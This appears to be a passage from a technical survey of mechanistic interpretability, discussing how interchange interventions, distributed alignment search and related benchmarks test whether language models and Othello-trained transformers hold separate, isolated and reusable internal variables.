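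### A network that keeps a record

A network can pass every test that swaps one variable at a time and still fail when two are swapped together. The following example is constructed, not taken from a trained model. The network receives two bits and stores one at site A and the other at site B. It also keeps a record of both elsewhere, in a location the researcher has put in the leftover set. Before answering, the network compares the two sites with the record. If at least one site matches, it uses the values at the sites. If both differ, it uses the values in the record. It then outputs the AND of the two values it used.

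On ordinary inputs the sites and the record always agree. When the researcher swaps A alone, B still matches the record, so the network correctly combines the new A with the old B. The same happens when the researcher swaps B alone, so single swaps score 100%.

A joint swap can make both sites disagree at once. If the bits are independent and each is 0 or 1 half the time, this happens in a quarter of joint swaps, and the network then answers as if nobody had intervened:

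| Base | Values copied in | Values the network uses | AND: required / given | XOR: required / given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 |

The four rows are equally likely, and the AND network gets two of them wrong, so it fails one joint swap in eight and scores 87.5% on joint swaps. Sites with no influence would score 62.5%. The errors are systematic, because the network is wrong on every joint swap that changes both values and should change the answer. If the researcher averaged equal numbers of A swaps, B swaps and joint swaps, however, the overall score would be 95.8%, and the missing 4% could easily be mistaken for noise.

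If the network outputs A XOR B instead, joint swaps also score 100%, even though the network discards both new values in a quarter of them, because flipping both bits never changes the answer. Testing more swaps wouldn't reveal the problem. The output is always the XOR of the values the researcher puts at the two sites, so even exact constructive abstraction holds. The problem would appear if the network had to output A alone, since joint swaps would then score only 75%.

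The equality task has the same limitation. Its answer depends only on whether L and R agree, and changing both never alters that. Distributed alignment search (DAS) got a perfect score on this task with joint swaps included, but those swaps could not have exposed a record of this kind. In the best run, L and R filled the whole layer and left no room for a record outside them, though the runs with smaller blocks did leave room.

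This failure can be harder to detect when there are more variables. A network with ten variables that used its record only when all ten sites disagreed would pass every swap of nine or fewer. Trained networks are unlikely to contain such an exact mechanism, but redundancy is common. In GPT-2, for example, several attention heads carry the same signal about name order. To detect this kind of failure, a researcher should report joint swaps separately, concentrate on those that change every variable involved, and ask several questions about the same internal state.

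### Overlapping directions

Interference can also arise without a backup copy, when features overlap. A layer with $n$ neurons has at most $n$ directions at right angles to one another. If it stores more than $n$ features, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition.

Let $u$ and $v$ be the directions of two features, each of length 1, with cosine $c = u \cdot v$. Suppose later layers read the second feature as $v \cdot h$, where $h$ is the current state. If a researcher moves the state by a distance $d$ along $u$, the readout of the other feature becomes

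$$v\cdot(h + d\,u) = v\cdot h + c\,d.$$

If the two directions are at right angles, $c$ is 0 and moving along one doesn't change the other readout. With $c = 0.1$, a move of 5 shifts the other readout by 0.5, and with $c = 0.5$ the shift is 2.5. Random directions in high-dimensional spaces interfere little because they are nearly at right angles. In 4,096 dimensions their cosine is typically about 1/64 in size, so the same move shifts the other readout by only about 0.08.

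Small side effects can add up when several variables are swapped at once. Suppose a later layer treats a feature as present when its readout exceeds 0.5, and the directions of four other features each have a cosine of 0.15 with that feature's direction. If the readout starts at 0, moving the state by 1 along each of three of those directions raises it to 0.45, which is still below the threshold. Moving the state along all four raises it to 0.6, so the layer treats the feature as present even though the swap wasn't meant to change it. Tests that swap at most three of the four variables would miss this interference.

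A network can tolerate a lot of overlap between features if few are ever active together. Suppose three features lie in a plane with directions 120° apart, so each pair has a cosine of −0.5. When one feature is on, the three readouts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and replacing negatives with zero recovers the right answer exactly. When two are on, each reads only 0.5. When all three are on, their directions cancel and the state is the same as when none is. This arrangement causes no errors in training if training never activates two features at once, but a joint swap that turned on all three would erase them.

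No rotation can turn these three features into separate variables, because a plane has two coordinates and an alignment must give each variable at least one of its own. With only two overlapping features in a plane, the interference comes from requiring perpendicular axes. If the researcher uses slanted axes along $u$ and $v$, changing one coordinate produces exactly the state that the network has for the new pair of values. DAS cannot use slanted axes, so some of the interference found with it may come from its perpendicular axes.

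### Changing one fact about a city

In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured interference in Llama2-7B, a language model from 2023. Their results are now mainly of historical interest because of the model's age, but later benchmarks reuse their design. They looked for a separate feature for each attribute of five kinds of entity (cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations). The attributes of a city were its country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and timezone.

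Suppose the base prompt is "Paris is in the continent of" and the source is a sentence about Tokyo. The researchers copy the continent feature from the last token of "Tokyo" to the last token of "Paris", and the model should now answer "Asia". When they repeat the swap with a base prompt about the language people speak in Paris, the model should still answer "French". The XOR example did not include different questions about the same state.

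Write $E$ for the base entity, $E'$ for the source, and $A_E$ for the value of attribute $A$ for $E$. Let $N_A(E \leftarrow E')$ be the model's answer to a question about attribute $A$ of $E$ after a swap of the feature under test. For the feature assigned to attribute $A$, one of $k$ attributes,

$$\text{Cause}(A) = \Pr\big[N_A(E\leftarrow E') = A_{E'}\big],$$
$$\text{Iso}(A) = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{A^*\neq A}\Pr\big[N_{A^*}(E\leftarrow E') = A^*_E\big],$$
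$$\text{Disentangle}(A) = \tfrac12\big(\text{Cause}(A) + \text{Iso}(A)\big).$$

RAVEL's Cause score measures whether a swap changes the targeted attribute as intended, and its Iso score measures whether other attributes stay the same. *HyperDAS* (2025), a later method that automates the search for where a network represents an attribute, uses the same two scores. Each swap in RAVEL has a single source and targets a single attribute, so the benchmark doesn't test what happens when several attributes are changed together.

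The researchers tested each method on entities they had not used to fit it and, separately, on new prompt wordings. The Disentangle scores, as percentages averaged over the five kinds of entity, were as follows:

| What the researchers swapped | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Selected neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
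| Subspace found by DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Subspace found by multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Ordinary DAS trains only for Cause. The multi-task version, which Huang and colleagues introduced, also penalises changes to the other attributes.

These numbers are less impressive than they look, because a feature with no effect on anything would still score about 50, with an Iso near 100 and a Cause near 0. Some learned features came close to that. For the past tense of unseen verbs, multi-task DAS had an Iso of 88.4 and a Cause of 1.2.

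The separate scores show that the extra training isolated the features much better but made them less effective. On unseen cities, ordinary DAS averaged 73.0 for Cause and 51.3 for Iso, while multi-task DAS averaged 57.1 and 89.8. Isolation also varied by layer, with the country feature's Iso score rising from about 0.5 in layer 8 to 0.8 in layer 16.

In the heat maps for cities, changing the continent feature found by ordinary DAS also changed the timezone 62% of the time. Multi-task DAS removed most of these side effects, which suggests that ordinary DAS had chosen a needlessly broad subspace. But multi-task DAS still could not separate country from language, or latitude from longitude.

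### Entangled features or dependent facts

Iso counts every change to another attribute as a failure. This makes sense if the algorithm is a table with an independent entry for each attribute. But a city's country determines its continent, with few exceptions. If a swap changes Paris's country to Japan and the model then gives its continent as Asia, its answers are consistent. An algorithm that works out the continent from the country predicts this change, so the result would be evidence for that algorithm even though it counts against the table.

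Whether a change is isolated therefore depends on the algorithm the researcher has in mind, because the algorithm determines which variables don't depend on the changed one and so should stay the same. Huang and colleagues recognise this, describing some of the resulting changes as ripple effects and treating evidence that two attributes cannot be separated as a finding about how the model organises knowledge.

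Some dependence comes from the wording of the answers. Many timezone labels begin with the name of a continent, as in "Asia/Shanghai", so part of the 62% may be due mostly to this naming convention. Country and language are also closely related, so a model could reasonably infer one from the other.

This explanation works less well for latitude and longitude, because knowing one tells you little about the other. The model may store them in overlapping directions because both are numbers in a similar range. The five supervised methods had trouble with the same pairs, which suggests that the cause is in the model rather than in any one method. However, all five looked only for linear features, and only in the residual stream at the last token of the name. They would have missed any part of an attribute that the model stores at another token or in another layer.

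Swapping each variable separately could help distinguish inference from overlap. If the model infers the continent from the country, swapping the country should change the continent, but swapping the continent should not change the country. Overlapping directions tend to interfere both ways, because the cosine between them is the same whichever one is swapped. In RAVEL, with ordinary DAS on unseen cities, the Iso score was 30.1 for the country feature and 67.3 for the continent feature. This asymmetry fits inference, but it could also arise because the data has 158 countries and only 6 continents, so a country feature has to carry more information about the city.

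Cities whose main language differs from their country's most common language would give a clearer test. For example, a researcher could copy the country feature from Montreal to Tokyo and then ask what language people in Tokyo speak. If the model outputs "French", the copied feature probably included Montreal's language as well as its country. If it outputs "English", the model more likely inferred the language from "Canada". Scores averaged over all pairs of cities cannot distinguish these cases.

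A joint swap would be an even more direct test. A researcher could swap in the country from Tokyo and the continent from Nairobi. If the continent has a site of its own, the model should answer "Japan" when asked for the country and "Africa" when asked for the continent, even though no real city is in both. If the two answers always changed together, it would be hard to argue that the model had two variables at that site.

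### Newer models and newer benchmarks

Mueller and colleagues included a version of the city task in their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, with three attributes and two newer models. Half the questions are about the swapped attribute and half are about the others, so one interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) figure combines effect and isolation, and an inert feature scores about 50%. In the best layer for each attribute, the scores were:

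| Model and what the researchers swapped | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, subspace found by DAS | 85 | 67 | 70 |
| Gemma-2-2B, whole state | 62 | 57 | 56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, subspace found by DAS | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, whole state | 62 | 53 | 57 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that the attributes can generally be localized and disentangled. That seems fair for the continent but is generous for the country, where DAS beats swapping the whole state by only about ten points. The country and language features are again the weaker ones, although these scores aren't directly comparable with RAVEL's.

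Their multiple-choice task gives better evidence of isolation. The algorithm first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter at that position. In the most demanding test, the source differs from the base in both the position of the right answer and the letters. Swapping the position should make the model print the base's letter at the source's position, while swapping the letter should make it print the source's letter, so the same swap cannot produce both results.

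In the best layers of Gemma-2-2B, DAS scored 93% for the position and 97% for the letter. These scores alone don't prove that the same layer holds both variables, because swapping the whole state scored 77% and 100%, presumably because the state held the position in one layer and the letter in another. Averages over layers are better evidence. DAS averaged 77% and 95%, compared with 44% and 61% for swapping the whole state, so in many layers DAS could change one variable without changing the other.

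The benchmark also includes two-digit addition, where attempts to isolate the carry variable had little success. Scores stayed at chance for Gemma-2-2B and reached at most 65% for Llama-3.1-8B. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a non-linear form.

The benchmark's naming task for GPT-2 involves separating the position of the repeated name from its identity. A search over four attention heads worked best when it assigned three to position and one to identity. Using directions within the heads instead reduced the mean squared error in the predicted preference between the two names from 2.45 to 2.20 for position and from 2.82 to 2.08 for identity. The two signals are therefore partly separate at the level of whole heads, but directions separate them more cleanly. As in the rest of the benchmark, each score comes from swapping one variable,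 so a set of features could score well and still behave like the network with the record.

Sparse autoencoders are a natural tool for superposition because they have so many features. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared isolation in more than 200 of them, covering seven types, using RAVEL and two tests based on deleting features. The paper used deletion because changing a few features can steer a model's behaviour even if a concept is spread over many, whereas removing the concept completely requires finding all the features that carry it.

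In one deletion test, targeted probe perturbation, the researchers train a separate classifier for each of several categories and delete the features most relevant to one category. A good score means that the classifier for that category gets worse and the others don't. In the other test, a classifier has learned to rely on two signals, such as profession and gender. Deleting the gender features should leave it relying on profession.

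The Matryoshka autoencoder, which learns nested sets of features from coarse to fine, did best on both tests and on RAVEL. Its advantage in isolating variables grew as it got larger. It did slightly worse than its rivals on the usual measures of how compactly and accurately an autoencoder reconstructs activations, so researchers who chose autoencoders by reconstruction alone would have missed its advantage.

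These results are mostly about the autoencoders. The deletion tests score external classifiers and don't run the rest of the language model, so they don't show that the model itself uses the features separately. Huang and colleagues add that swapping autoencoder features is faithful to the model only insofar as the autoencoder reconstructs the original activations.

Dependent facts also cause problems here. Every pig is a mammal, so an autoencoder that has to keep few features active can activate one fewer for pigs by learning "pig" and "mammal other than a pig" instead of "pig" and "mammal". Karvonen and colleagues measure this effect, known as feature absorption. A researcher who deleted the apparent mammal feature would see no change in how the language model handles pigs, and might wrongly conclude that the model represents pigs separately from other mammals.

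## Whether a passed test carries over to new combinations and tasks

Whether a network has separate parts matters mostly for predicting how it will behave on untested inputs. If it has one part for each variable and uses that part wherever the variable comes up, it should handle combinations that were not in its training data. An alignment found on some inputs should also hold on others, because the network would be using the same part. Csordás and colleagues give the example of a network that evaluates both $a \times b$ and $(c+d) \times e$. If it uses a single multiplier for both, training on the larger numbers multiplied in the second expression would also prepare it for larger numbers in the first. However, neither separate parts nor good behaviour on new combinations guarantees the other.

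### When two inputs always agree

Suppose a network has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1. Two hidden units copy them, so $h_1 = x_1$ and $h_2 = x_2$. The output copies $h_1$, so $x_2$ has no influence on the output.

Suppose a researcher tests this network only on (0, 0) and (1, 1). The proposed algorithm is a chain in which B copies A and the output copies B. The researcher assigns A to $x_2$ and B to $h_1$. The algorithm gives the right answer on both inputs, and every swap of B between them succeeds. So the abstraction passes, although it credits the output to an input that does nothing. Sources in which the two inputs disagree expose the mistake:

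| Base | Source for B | Algorithm's output | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |

Swapping only $x_2$ would also expose it, but that amounts to running the network on (0, 1) or (1, 0), the inputs the researcher had left out.

Restricting the explanation to inputs where $x_1 = x_2$ would remove its false predictions, and explanations that hold only on a narrow range of inputs are often useful. But this one would still be wrong about how the network works, because the output comes from $x_1$ even on (0, 0) and (1, 1).

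Features of real text often occur together. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, consider a method that learns concepts from changes between paired texts. If sentiment and topic always change together, the method won't recover either one separately, so a researcher needs some pairs in which only the sentiment changes. They also argue that if changing an activation makes a model refuse harmful requests, this supports a claim about the tested prompts, but not about new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals).

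Source inputs in which features vary independently can distinguish only the features that the researcher thought to vary. A researcher could always construct a second network that matches the first on every tested input but differs on an untested one, so no test set can rule out every alternative without some assumption about how networks compute.

### Sorting inputs by whether swaps work

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is an average, so a middling score could mean that an interpretation works fairly well on all inputs, or perfectly on some and not at all on others. *Bucketing the Good Apples* offers a way to tell these cases apart. The researchers keep only inputs the model answers correctly and link two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions. They then search for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs are linked, and train a classifier to predict which group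 a new input belongs to.

Their simplest test used GPT-2 Small, fine-tuned to evaluate "($o_1$ and $o_2$) or $o_3$", where each $o$ is a comparison between two tokens. The model reached 99.7% accuracy. Distributed alignment search (DAS) found an early site for the final answer with an IIA of about 0.78. In the main group of linked inputs, "$o_1$ and $o_2$" was almost always false, so the answer almost always equalled $o_3$. The site evidently held $o_3$ rather than the answer. The score fits this reading, because a site that held exactly $o_3$ would score 0.81 as a site for the answer if the three comparisons were independent and each was true half the time.

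Repeating the procedure revealed a variable for "$o_1$ and $o_2$", and then one for $o_1$ alone. This supported the original formula over "($o_1$ or $o_3$) and ($o_2$ or $o_3$)". Accuracy could not have distinguished the two formulas because they are logically equivalent.

The second test gave Gemma-2-2B-Instruct lists of ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question such as "Who filled a cup?" The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer using a variable for the statement's position in the list. At layer 15, only 24% of pairs were linked. Swaps worked for positions 0, 1, 2 and 9 (counting from 0) and mostly failed for positions 3 to 8. A classifier that used only the position selected new inputs with an IIA of 90%, and one that used sparse autoencoder features selected inputs with an IIA of 98%.

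The model still answered over 98% of the questions correctly, including those about the middle of the list, so it must use something instead of, or in addition to, position to find those answers. The interpretation covered only four of the ten positions to which the model's behaviour carried over.

The third test used the RAVEL city task again, with Llama-3.1-8B and the multi-task version of DAS. The feature for a city's language had an IIA of 14.3% on held-out data, and only about 10% of pairs were linked. A group of English-speaking cities and a group of Spanish-speaking cities each had an IIA of about 98%. These high scores mean very little, because when both cities are English-speaking, the correct answer after the swap is still "English", and a site with no influence would also pass. (The toy task has a similar group, in which "$o_1$ and $o_2$" is always true and so is every answer.)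 Searching for inputs on which swaps succeed can therefore select inputs on which any site would pass, so each group needs its own baseline from a site with no influence.

The position result doesn't have this problem, because swaps between different positions should change the answer. All three tests mostly used single-variable hypotheses. The researchers expect large groups to be harder to find when several variables interact.

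### Predicting answers on unfamiliar inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard think we should judge whether an alignment map explains anything by whether it carries over in this way. Suppose a child can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation. If the child has the general algorithm for hierarchical equality and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, because the same comparison works on arrows. If the child fails, we should conclude that the internal state we labelled "same" represented, at best, sameness within a limited domain.

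DAS, too, might find a variable that exists only on the inputs used for the search. A more flexible map increases this risk.

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether they could use such a variable, found on ordinary prompts, to predict which unfamiliar prompts Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly. The method that worked best was counterfactual simulation.

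1. Find the variable's subspace with DAS, using ordinary prompts.
2. Run the model on an unfamiliar prompt and record its answer, which may be wrong.
3. Copy the variable's value from that run into runs on several ordinary prompts that the model answers correctly.
4. Count how often the result is what the algorithm gives for the value implied by the recorded answer. A high count predicts that the answer is right.

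A value copied from the new prompt into a familiar one should work if the model solved the new prompt in its usual way, but probably won't if the model used a different method.

There were five tasks and ten kinds of change that left the underlying problem alone, such as replacing dollars with lira or adding typos. The measure is the chance that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing. These are the results for the price task and the naming task (indirect object identification), with the best settings for the model's own confidence:

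| Predictor | Prices, usual | Prices, new currency format | Names, usual | Names, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Classifier on the last token | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Classifier on the causal variable | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.91 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On ordinary price questions, a classifier trained on the last token predicted better than simulation. With a new currency format, the classifier lost most of its advantage over guessing, while simulation lost little. Simulation came first in eight of the ten changed settings and beat earlier methods by 13.84% on average. A classifier trained on the causal variable itself also did badly with the new currency format, so reading the right variable wasn't enough. Testing whether the variable's value still had its causal effect helped.

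This is good evidence that DAS had found something real on these tasks rather than a quirk of the prompts used to find it. It also reveals a limit to the model's modularity. An independent part for comparing numbers would not be affected by the currency sign, which has nothing to do with whether a number lies between two others. But changing the format lowered accuracy from 96% to 91%, and the errors tended to be cases in which the variable no longer worked as usual.

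Huang and colleagues also found that subspaces with higher IIA generally better predicted whether the model would answer correctly, but this relationship disappeared as IIA approached 1. Some sites in early layers had high IIA but predicted correctness poorly on unfamiliar prompts, probably because the model computes the variables at those sites easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. Two sites with equally high IIA can therefore differ greatly in how well they predict correctness on new inputs, and the researchers suggest using predictive power to choose between them.

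### One part doing several jobs

Early evidence on reuse was discouraging. Csordás and colleagues also studied SCAN, a task in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into "JUMP JUMP". They trained networks on all kinds of commands, then learned a mask that kept only the weights needed for a subset of them. In one subset, "jump" appeared only by itself. The subset still used every rule, so if a network applied general rules, the remaining weights should also have handled "jump twice". Instead, accuracy on the missing combinations fell sharply. In a recurrent network, the mask had removed almost half of the output weights for "JUMP". Masks learned on easy mathematics problems also did worse on hard problems with the same rules.

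Csordás and colleagues concluded that these networks had learned patterns specific to certain combinations. This is the most likely interpretation, but a mask that removes everything it can might also find a shortcut through a network that normally applies a general rule. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) also object, in *Break It Down*, that nobody had looked for a subnetwork that performs a step such as "repeat".

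They looked for such steps themselves. In one of their tasks, a network saw four images and had to pick the one that broke a rule, such as one shape being inside another and touching it. They learned a mask for "inside", checked that the weights it kept could judge "inside" but not "touching", and then deleted those weights from the full network to see whether this impaired only "inside". In many image and language networks, deleting the weights for one step impaired only that step. The results were mixed for rules about number and contact. "Touching" had a compact subnetwork, but number was spread more widely. Three of the patterns they reported were no stronger than those in networks with random weights. Pretraining made the parts more distinct in language models but not in image models.

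These subnetworks are evidence of separate mechanisms but not of reuse, because each performed its function within a single task. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a subnetwork that works across tasks. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, which later layers turn into February, rather than moving six steps around the circle in which it represents months. It does the same for weekdays and hours.

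Several kinds of evidence point to the feed-forward block in layer 18. Just before that block, DAS could swap the month or the number of months with an IIA above 95%. Just after it, the score for the month fell by about 80 points, and DAS could swap the answer instead. The researchers also copied states between tasks. Copying the sum from "6+8=" into any question about months tended to make the model answer "February", about as reliably as it answers such questions on its own. Copying in the other direction made the model print the expected sum (sometimes with an extra 100) in over 60% of cases, and never a month. Sums of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but they produced different numbers, so at this stage the model had not yet reduced them to a month.

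Only 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the block, write strongly to the subspace for the sum. Deleting them cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, whereas deleting every other neuron in the block left it at 86%. The neurons that mattered for months and weekdays were all among these 28, as were all but one of those that mattered for hours.

This is much better evidence of reuse than a high IIA for each task, since four separate adders could have produced four high scores. But the evidence covers only one model and one operation, and Feucht and colleagues did not study how later layers convert sums into months. The result also fits the older finding that sharing depends on where numbers come in and go out. Csordás and colleagues had suggested that networks rarely reuse parts because it is hard for them to route different data to the same place. In Llama, information about the month and the number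 of months reaches the last token before layer 18, as do the two numbers in ordinary addition, which may make a shared adder possible.

A model that contains a working adder can still give wrong answers. Llama got 82% of the month questions right when the offset was at most a year, and did worst when the answer fell in a new year. The researchers took questions it had answered wrongly, such as "twenty months after October", and copied the internal sum into an addition prompt. Llama then gave the correct sum, 30 in this example, in 63% of the interventions, which suggests that in those cases the adder had worked and a later step had failed.

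The adder also does not resemble the method taught in school. Its neurons form clusters that track the sum's remainder after division by 2, 5, 10 and larger numbers, and these remainders together determine the total. This may partly explain why searches for a carry variable in the same model had little success. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports a related mismatch during training, in which transformers learning to add several numbers mastered the digits in the reverse of the order that the human procedure would suggest. The pattern appeared in networks from 10 million to 100 million parameters and in a fine-tuned Pythia model with 1 billion. A network can therefore have a reusable part for a task and still fail a test for the algorithm that a person would write down.

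### What success on new combinations implies

Larger networks can learn to handle new combinations without built-in modules. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, found that more data and larger models were enough, provided the training examples covered the space of tasks well. When networks succeeded, a linear function could recover the task's components from their activations. *COGITAO* (2025) tested whether larger networks did better on visual puzzles and found no noticeable gain between 1 million and 25 million parameters. The two results may be compatible, because those networks are tiny and each had 100,000 training examples.

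Coverage seems to matter more than quantity. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained image classifiers on pairs of attributes such as colour and shape, controlling how many values each attribute had and how many combinations the classifier saw. More images of the same combinations didn't help with unseen ones, but more values and more combinations did. With enough variety, the networks developed additive representations, in which the state for a red square is a vector for red plus a vector for square:

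$$u_{\text{red, square}} = u_{\text{red}} + u_{\text{square}}.$$

This explains how a network can manage a combination it has never seen. Three known states fix the fourth:

$$u_{\text{red, circle}} = u_{\text{red, square}} + u_{\text{blue, circle}} - u_{\text{blue, square}}.$$

Uselis and colleagues prove that, with such a representation, two combinations per value are enough for perfect performance on all the others. Large pretrained image models did better than chance on unseen combinations but were far from perfect, which suggests they only partly have this structure.

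Additive vectors may still overlap. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) gives a stronger result for attributes with two values each. If a standard training method fits linear classifiers to the representation, then additive vectors at right angles across attributes are necessary and sufficient for the paper's version of compositional generalization. This is the best support for inferring structure from behaviour, because DAS also assumes right angles, which keep a change in one variable from disturbing another. However, the result depends on linear classifiers, and the structure it implies is in the states.

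Success on new combinations does not imply that a network has separate mechanisms. In the small conjunction network from earlier, the hidden state for (1, 1) is the sum of the states for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so a later layer could read both inputs correctly even if (1, 1) had never come up in training. Yet both hidden neurons respond to both inputs. Success also does not imply that a network reuses a mechanism, since the networks with two adders added both pairs perfectly without sharing an adder.

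Separate mechanisms can help when new inputs lie outside the training range. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) describes networks that learned a bell-shaped function of two inputs. A network with a separate block for each input extended the function correctly to a region with no training examples, and its blocks had learned the quadratic functions that the bell shape is built from. Fully connected networks and networks with a narrow middle layer left a large gap there. But the successful architecture matched the structure of the problem from the start, so the experiment shows that the right modules help, not that networks find them unaided.

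Failure on new combinations is weak evidence against modularity. Lepori and colleagues imagine a system that represents colour and shape entirely separately but has learned that blue things are rare and red things common. Shown a blue circle, it might well answer "red circle" because of what it has learned about colours.

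## What has been found in networks that track a world

Most of the experiments so far involved one or two internal variables. A model of a situation needs many, and it has to update them as the situation changes. Researchers have looked for such variables in transformers that track a board game, language models that track what the characters in a story know, and transformers that predict the combined output of several hidden processes. In each case they found variables in identifiable places, but they found much less evidence that each variable has its own mechanism.

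### An Othello board inside a transformer

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its only input was a list of square names, such as C5 and F4, with no information about the board, the colours or the rules.

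Othello-GPT's top-ranked move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. It can't have memorised the games, because a version trained without the quarter of all possible games that open with C5 still had an error rate of just 0.02%.

The researchers then trained probes to read each square from the network's activations. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares in every layer, not much better than on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer misclassified as few as 1.7%, compared with roughly 26% on an untrained network.

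To test whether the network used this board, they chose a square in each of 1,000 positions and adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe decoded a different disc there. They then compared the network's top-ranked moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both missing and illegal moves as errors. The average fell from 2.68 errors without the edit to 0.12 with it. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

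Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the network does represent the board linearly. It records whether each disc belongs to the player about to move, whereas the earlier probes had looked for black and white. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were up to 99.6% accurate. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn, so finding its colour means comparing whose disc it is with whose turn it is. A weighted sum can't do that, just as it can't compare L with R in the equality task. Whether the variable seemed to have a simple location therefore depended on how the researchers had defined it.

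With the new definition, adding a fixed direction to the activations in each layer was enough to change a disc's owner. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. The finding holds for more than one architecture. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including T5, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and found very similar board features in all of them.

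These edits push the activations towards a chosen value, whereas a swap copies the value from another run. They still test isolation fairly well. The whole list of legal moves has to match the edited board, so an edit that also disturbed a neighbouring disc would often add or remove a move. The disturbance would go undetected only if that disc affected no legal move.

In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) edited several squares at once, again with almost no errors. For each test board, they searched every combination of ten edit strengths per edited square. Their result is therefore good evidence that a suitable joint edit exists, but weaker evidence that one fixed edit per square always works.

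They also found structure that separate probes miss. With 64 squares and three possible states, the linear probes use 192 directions. Lee and colleagues instead gave each square $s$ a vector $r_s$ and each state $c$ a vector $f_c$, and scored every pair as

$$\text{score}(s,c) = r_s^{\top} B\, f_c,$$

where $B$ is a matrix that the probe computes from the current activations. With 52 numbers per square and two per state, this probe was 99% accurate and had only 58% as many parameters as the separate probes. Ordinary compression of the separate probes to the same size gave 85%. About 60% of the nearest neighbours of each square's vector belonged to adjacent squares on the board, although the input never says which squares are adjacent.

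Lee and colleagues' probe describes how the directions relate to one another. They explicitly do not claim that the network has one part for squares and another for their states, or that it computes such products. They leave the connection to the network's mechanisms for future work.

### Many local rules for one board

A transformer can't easily store the board and update it after each move, as a programmer would. Nanda and colleagues point out that this would need as many layers as the game has moves. A game can last 60 moves, and Othello-GPT has eight layers.

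In 2024, researchers who traced the computation concluded that the network probably works out who owns each disc from a "bag of heuristics", meaning many local rules that are often right but not always. They could not rule out that it also contains a more compact algorithm. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one such rule, found in a neuron near the start of the network. If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is often right, but the opponent may have played A4 to trap discs along a different line, and then other neurons have to outweigh the mistake.

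An invented example shows why such a board is still easy to edit. Suppose later layers treat B4 as "yours" when the activations have a positive total along B4's direction, and as "mine" when the total is negative. Three rules contribute +2, +1 and −1.5, so the total is 1.5. If a researcher subtracts 3 along this direction, the total becomes −1.5, and every later neuron that reads it treats B4 as "mine". The edit changes none of the rules, and it would have worked equally well if a single neuron had supplied the whole 1.5.

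The residual stream is a running total, so each square can have its own direction even though many rules contribute to each square and a single rule, like the one for A4, contributes to three. The variables are then localized and largely isolated, but they don't have separate mechanisms.

In one example, Li and colleagues edited a single layer to change the disc on C4, and the next layer changed it back. Later layers also draw on activations from earlier moves, which the edit did not alter. The change lasted only when the researchers repeated it, and they got their best results by editing five layers in succession. The network therefore doesn't keep the state of C4 in just one layer.

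The network can compute which squares are empty without guesswork, using only a list of past moves, because a filled square never becomes empty again. Nanda and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layer supply this list. A probe for empty squares was 76.8% accurate before those heads and 98.9% accurate immediately after them.

The network must then work out the legal moves from the board, and the neurons involved are also very specific. Singh and colleagues tried to predict each neuron's activation with a small decision tree that checks at most four features of the board. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Some of these neurons detect when a disc placed on a particular square would trap discs along a particular diagonal.

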